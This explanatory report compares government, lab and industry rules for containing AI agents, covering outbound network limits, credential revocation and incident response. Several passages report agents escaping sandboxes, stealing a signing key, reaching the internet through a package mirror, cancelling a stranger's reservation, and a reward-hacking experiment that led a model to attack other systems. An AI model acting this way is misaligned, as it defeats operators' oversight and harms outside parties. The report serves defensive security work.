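On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST lists them under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" means AI here, because a September executive order told US agencies to use that term.

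National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says operators should limit an agent's network access to a strict allowlist and route it through a monitored gateway. After an incident, they should revoke any credentials the agent accessed. Before restarting, they should check that the allowlist, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before deploying them. Neither summary gives a deadline for revoking credentials.

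The practices cover "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies treat anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. If Acme's coding agent followed a comment planted in a bug report, the agencies wouldn't count that as a "control incident."

On May 1, CISA (2026) announced the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which it co-authored and which covers ordinary business use. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance contains more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. It recommends that operators revoke elevated rights "immediately when finished". The agencies rely partly on human approval to control network access, and TechInformed reports that they give outbound connections as an example of an action that should need it. Human approval would work for an agent that rarely goes online, but not for one that downloads files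 dozens of times a minute.

More detailed official rules don't exist yet. NIST is adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. As of October 20, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered an outline only for predictive AI, and the agent versions were still proposals. In November, NIST published a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report identifies credential revocation as one of the areas that need more attention.

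The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the most demanding advice on credentials (CoSAI, 2026). It recommends creating secrets for a single task and revoking them automatically when the task is complete. It also recommends running an automated test before every agent run to confirm that the sandbox has no outbound access.

### The requirements compared

| Source | Is outbound denial the default? | Must operators test it? | Must they revoke credentials? | Time stated |
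|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside evaluators | Yes, except for the model's API | Before every evaluation | Not mentioned | None |
| Anthropic, own clusters | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, research sandboxes | Yes for high-risk workloads; approved destinations for others | Regularly, with automated tools | Not mentioned | 30 minutes to notify staff, 30 to pause; none for revocation |
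| AISI, cyber tests | Yes, unless staff justify access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes, with a strict allowlist | Before deployment and before any restart | Yes, if an agent accessed them | None in the summaries |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Human approval for outbound connections | General reassessment as threats change | Yes | "Immediately" |
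| CoSAI | Yes | Before every run | Yes, automatically | At the end of the task |

Network rules are much more common than revocation rules. All seven entries in the table restrict outbound traffic in some way, but four have no revocation requirement and none gives a revocation time in seconds or minutes. The only such figure is the 60-second limit for a kill switch in AEGIS, which is still a draft.

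There are some good reasons for this. Anthropic's evaluators keep the API keys outside the sandbox, which leaves less for an agent to steal. In several of the summer's incidents, agents used strangers' credentials, which no operator's rule could have revoked. A company can also enforce a network rule on its own machines, but its revocation times depend on other companies, such as Google, whose API keys are slow to stop working after revocation. But these reasons don't apply to OpenAI's plan, because agents stole a signing key from a service that OpenAI ran, and OpenAI could have set a deadline for replacing such keys.

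The network rules also leave details unspecified. Anthropic requires evaluators to verify the sandbox but doesn't list the connections they should try, so two evaluators could both follow the rule and test quite different things. OpenAI doesn't define how often "regularly" is, and AISI hasn't published what counts as a good enough reason for internet access.

### Closing every outbound path

*Agent Sandboxing*, published by OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, argues that an agent should have no outbound path, even through a proxy. The operator copies the necessary packages into an internal registry beforehand, replaces outside services with local imitations, and sets the firewall to drop all other traffic. OpenHands is concerned that a flaw in the proxy can open an indirect path to the internet.

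OpenAI's own response to the July intrusion supports this. Besides removing Artifactory, OpenAI at first denied its research sandboxes all outbound access.

OpenHands recommends Artifactory, among other products, for the internal registry, and OpenAI was already using Artifactory. OpenHands expects an agent that compromises the registry to fail rather than escape. That holds only if the registry can't reach the internet, yet OpenHands also tells operators to keep it synchronised with the public registries. Unless a separate machine that the agent can't reach brings in the new packages, the registry is another filtered path to the internet. OpenHands concedes that keeping the registry and the imitations current is a real burden.

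Even the strictest of these rules allows one connection, because Anthropic's evaluators must let the sandbox contact the model's API. CoSAI cites tests of nine models in which some used that connection to reach outside sites, so evaluators also have to check what the API can fetch for a model.

### Keeping a filtered and monitored path

OpenAI's original sandbox followed this approach. OpenAI expected its internal mirrors to supply packages more reliably and with less direct exposure than public registries.

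AISI has a different reason, which is that it wants its tests to be realistic. The argument for sealed sandboxes tends to leave this out. If a model looks less capable in a sealed sandbox than it would be in an attacker's hands, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Many more people would then be exposed to harm after the release than the sealed sandbox protected during the test.

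Monitoring a connection can also reveal misbehavior. AISI caught its agent because of unusual traffic leaving a test machine. A closed sandbox can also expose misbehavior, but only if someone monitors the failed connection attempts, which is why CoSAI recommends alerts for blocked connections.

Anthropic's condition for exceptions seems like the right standard for this position, since a monitored path is safe only to the extent that the operator can stop a run. AISI would not have met that standard in July, when agents acted outside the test's scope for up to three days before the alert. Its new monitoring may allow it to do so.

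### Putting identity and short-lived credentials first

Some harmful actions don't cross a network boundary. CoSAI describes a consumer agent running on Claude that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class in Australia. The agent used an API it was allowed to use, so no sandbox would have stopped it. CoSAI wants the credential to specify whose reservations the agent may change.

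Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls a related problem "authority drift". Developers keep connecting an agent to more tools, or give it broad access because that is quicker to set up, until nobody can list everything it can reach. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* raises a similar concern about the October practices, which call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but leave out the identities and API tokens that a deployed agent uses for most of its work. The article recommends a separate short-lived, revocable credential for every agent.

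Short token lifetimes can also help because attackers use stolen credentials quickly. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. If an attacker copies a new token at the moment of infection and tries to use it eight minutes later, a five-minute token has expired, while a one-hour token has another 52 minutes to run. An attacker who acts faster than average might still use the five-minute token before it expires.

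The evidence here comes largely from people who sell security products. Kovalsky works for Netskope, and the TechRadar author co-founded Mitiga. The gym case is still a fair objection to relying on network rules, but it doesn't support short credential lifetimes, because the agent could have cancelled the reservation with a five-minute token. The missing control was a limit on the agent's permissions. An operator also can't shorten the life of credentials that an agent finds on the internet.

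### Relying less on containment

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, see the intrusion as a warning that developers have trouble containing capable models. They expect worse incidents unless work on safeguards and alignment advances at least as fast as the models do. They want lawmakers to support independent checks of companies' safety work and to require safety cases before high-stakes deployments. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

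They argue that a sandbox leaves in place whatever made the model try to get out, and that the next model will be better at escaping, but they don't propose giving up sandboxes. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It now assumes that models may find new flaws and attack the controls themselves, and it wants several independent controls for each security goal.

The best evidence that training matters is an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. In simulations, it then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, including those of outside parties. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. So a developer can change how often a model tries to break out, which matters a great deal to someone who runs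 thousands of agents and can't tolerate even one escape.

Nobody can check a model's alignment before a run the way they can check a firewall. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, and it suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents. Operators who use downloadable models have even less assurance, because anyone can train the safeguards out of those models. CoSAI therefore thinks the sandbox must contain even a model that is trying to escape.

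### How often agents can take over a permitted service

The case for closing every path depends heavily on how often agents find and exploit open ones, and nobody knows that rate. At OpenAI, agents got back onto the internet through Artifactory within two days of a repair. The US agencies, as quoted by National Law Review, tell operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

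By contrast, Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found no escape from its standard sandbox. Both findings can be true, because few operators work under conditions like OpenAI's, which ran tens of thousands of agents with a shared service in reach, on tasks that included many no model had ever solved. It would help to know how often a particular model takes over a particular service in a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic could publish something close to this, since it already has unreleased models attack its virtual machines to find weaknesses.

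### How much work needs the live internet

In the benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues, the network rule alone made only one of 89 tasks impossible, which suggests that coding agents need outbound network access less than one might think. But those agents could still reach 205 domains. An operator who loads packages beforehand has to predict what the agent will need, which is easier for a repeated test than for ordinary software work. An agent that fills in forms on arbitrary websites can't work offline unless somebody builds copies of the sites.

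Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to grant internet access case by case, but neither has yet published how many requests it receives and approves. Outsiders could use those figures to see how much of this work needs a connection.

### Whether people respond in time

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour" (quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026). AISI needed about an hour to stop its runs in July, and OpenAI needed more than five hours to begin stopping its own. Participants in NIST's workshop also warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

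If Roth is right, OpenAI's 30-minute rule is ambitious. MeriTalk reports that CISA's November 30 alert about attackers who use AI agents tells organisations to name in advance the people who may act to contain an attack. Roth would rather reduce what attackers can target, and wants a justification for every long-lived credential and outside connection.

In Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations, a classifier now checks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a person. A false alarm in an evaluation means repeating one run, so an automatic stop is easy to justify there. A company whose agents handle customer orders would lose business with each false alarm, and is more likely to want a person to decide whether to stop the agent.
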